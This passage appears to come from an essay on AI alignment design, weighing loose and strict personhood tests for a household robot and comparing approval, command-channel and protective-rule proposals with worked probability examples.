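Designers can use different tests of personhood for different purposes. A robot could have a loose test for whom it must not harm and a strict one for whose preferences it serves, because the errors have different consequences. Walking around a mannequin delays the robot by a few seconds, which is less serious than walking into a person and possibly injuring her. But if the robot tries to serve preferences it wrongly attributes to the mannequin, its whole plan can change.

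Let q be the robot's probability that something is a person. If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, and going straight ahead would certainly injure a person, the detour is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.001. The designers might require q to be at least 0.99 before the robot counts something's preferences. If the robot assigns the mannequin a q of 0.05, it walks around it but does not count it as having a preference about the window, and Ada hardly notices the mistake.

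Suppose the robot gives Ben a q of 0.9, perhaps because he is half hidden by a blanket. He fails the strict test, so the robot considers only Ada's ratings and may choose a plan that bores him all evening. But he easily passes the loose test, so the robot is not allowed to lock him out in the snow to gain 0.01 for Ada. Together, the two tests limit how badly a misidentified person can fare without making the robot serve him.

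The protective rule needs its own model of harm. That model can list collisions, burns, poisoning and confinement, which are bad for nearly everyone, so the robot doesn't have to learn Ben's preferences. But a general list will miss some harms, such as an allergic reaction to a meal that is safe for anyone without Ben's allergy.

Many false positives together can rule out most of the robot's plans. Suppose each object that passes the loose test rules out 2% of the plans, independently of the others. With 50 such objects, 0.98⁵⁰ or about 36% of the plans remain. With 200, fewer than 2% remain, and the robot may have no permitted way to reach Ada when she falls. False positives in these numbers are realistic in poor conditions, since the detector that Taylor and colleagues recalibrated for night driving produced up to 117 in a single image.

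Designers could weigh possible harm by its probability instead of forbidding it. If the robot gives each of 117 false alarms a probability q of 0.01 of being a person, together they count as 1.17 people, more than Ada. This weighting would be right if the probabilities were accurate. But a cautious designer may deliberately set them too high, and the robot can then neglect Ada to avoid harming mannequins.

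### The same two errors under each proposal

| Proposal | What it must still identify | A thing counted as a person | A person left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | Whose ratings the system learns from | No effect unless it supplies ratings or the overseer makes the same mistake | Depends on the overseer's concern for that person |
| Command channel | The channel, and outside the model, who controls it | No effect unless it can send commands | Depends on the principal's orders and any outside limits |
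| Human power | Every human, and what each can do | Can make the robot take choices from real people | The robot may take that person's options |
| Separate tests | Anything that might be a person, and the principal | Gets protection but no vote; costly if there are many | Keeps protection unless the loose test fails too |

Approval and command channels work well despite the mannequin because it can't rate an action or press a button. But they don't protect Ben independently of what Ada approves or orders. Adding a loose protective test to the command channel would fill much of this gap by stopping the robot from harming anyone who might be a person, even on Ada's orders. The designers would then have to decide whether Ada could switch the test off. Letting her do so would also let anyone who took control of the panel switch it off, but without that option, a robot that mistook a burning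 curtain for a person might refuse her order to pull it down.
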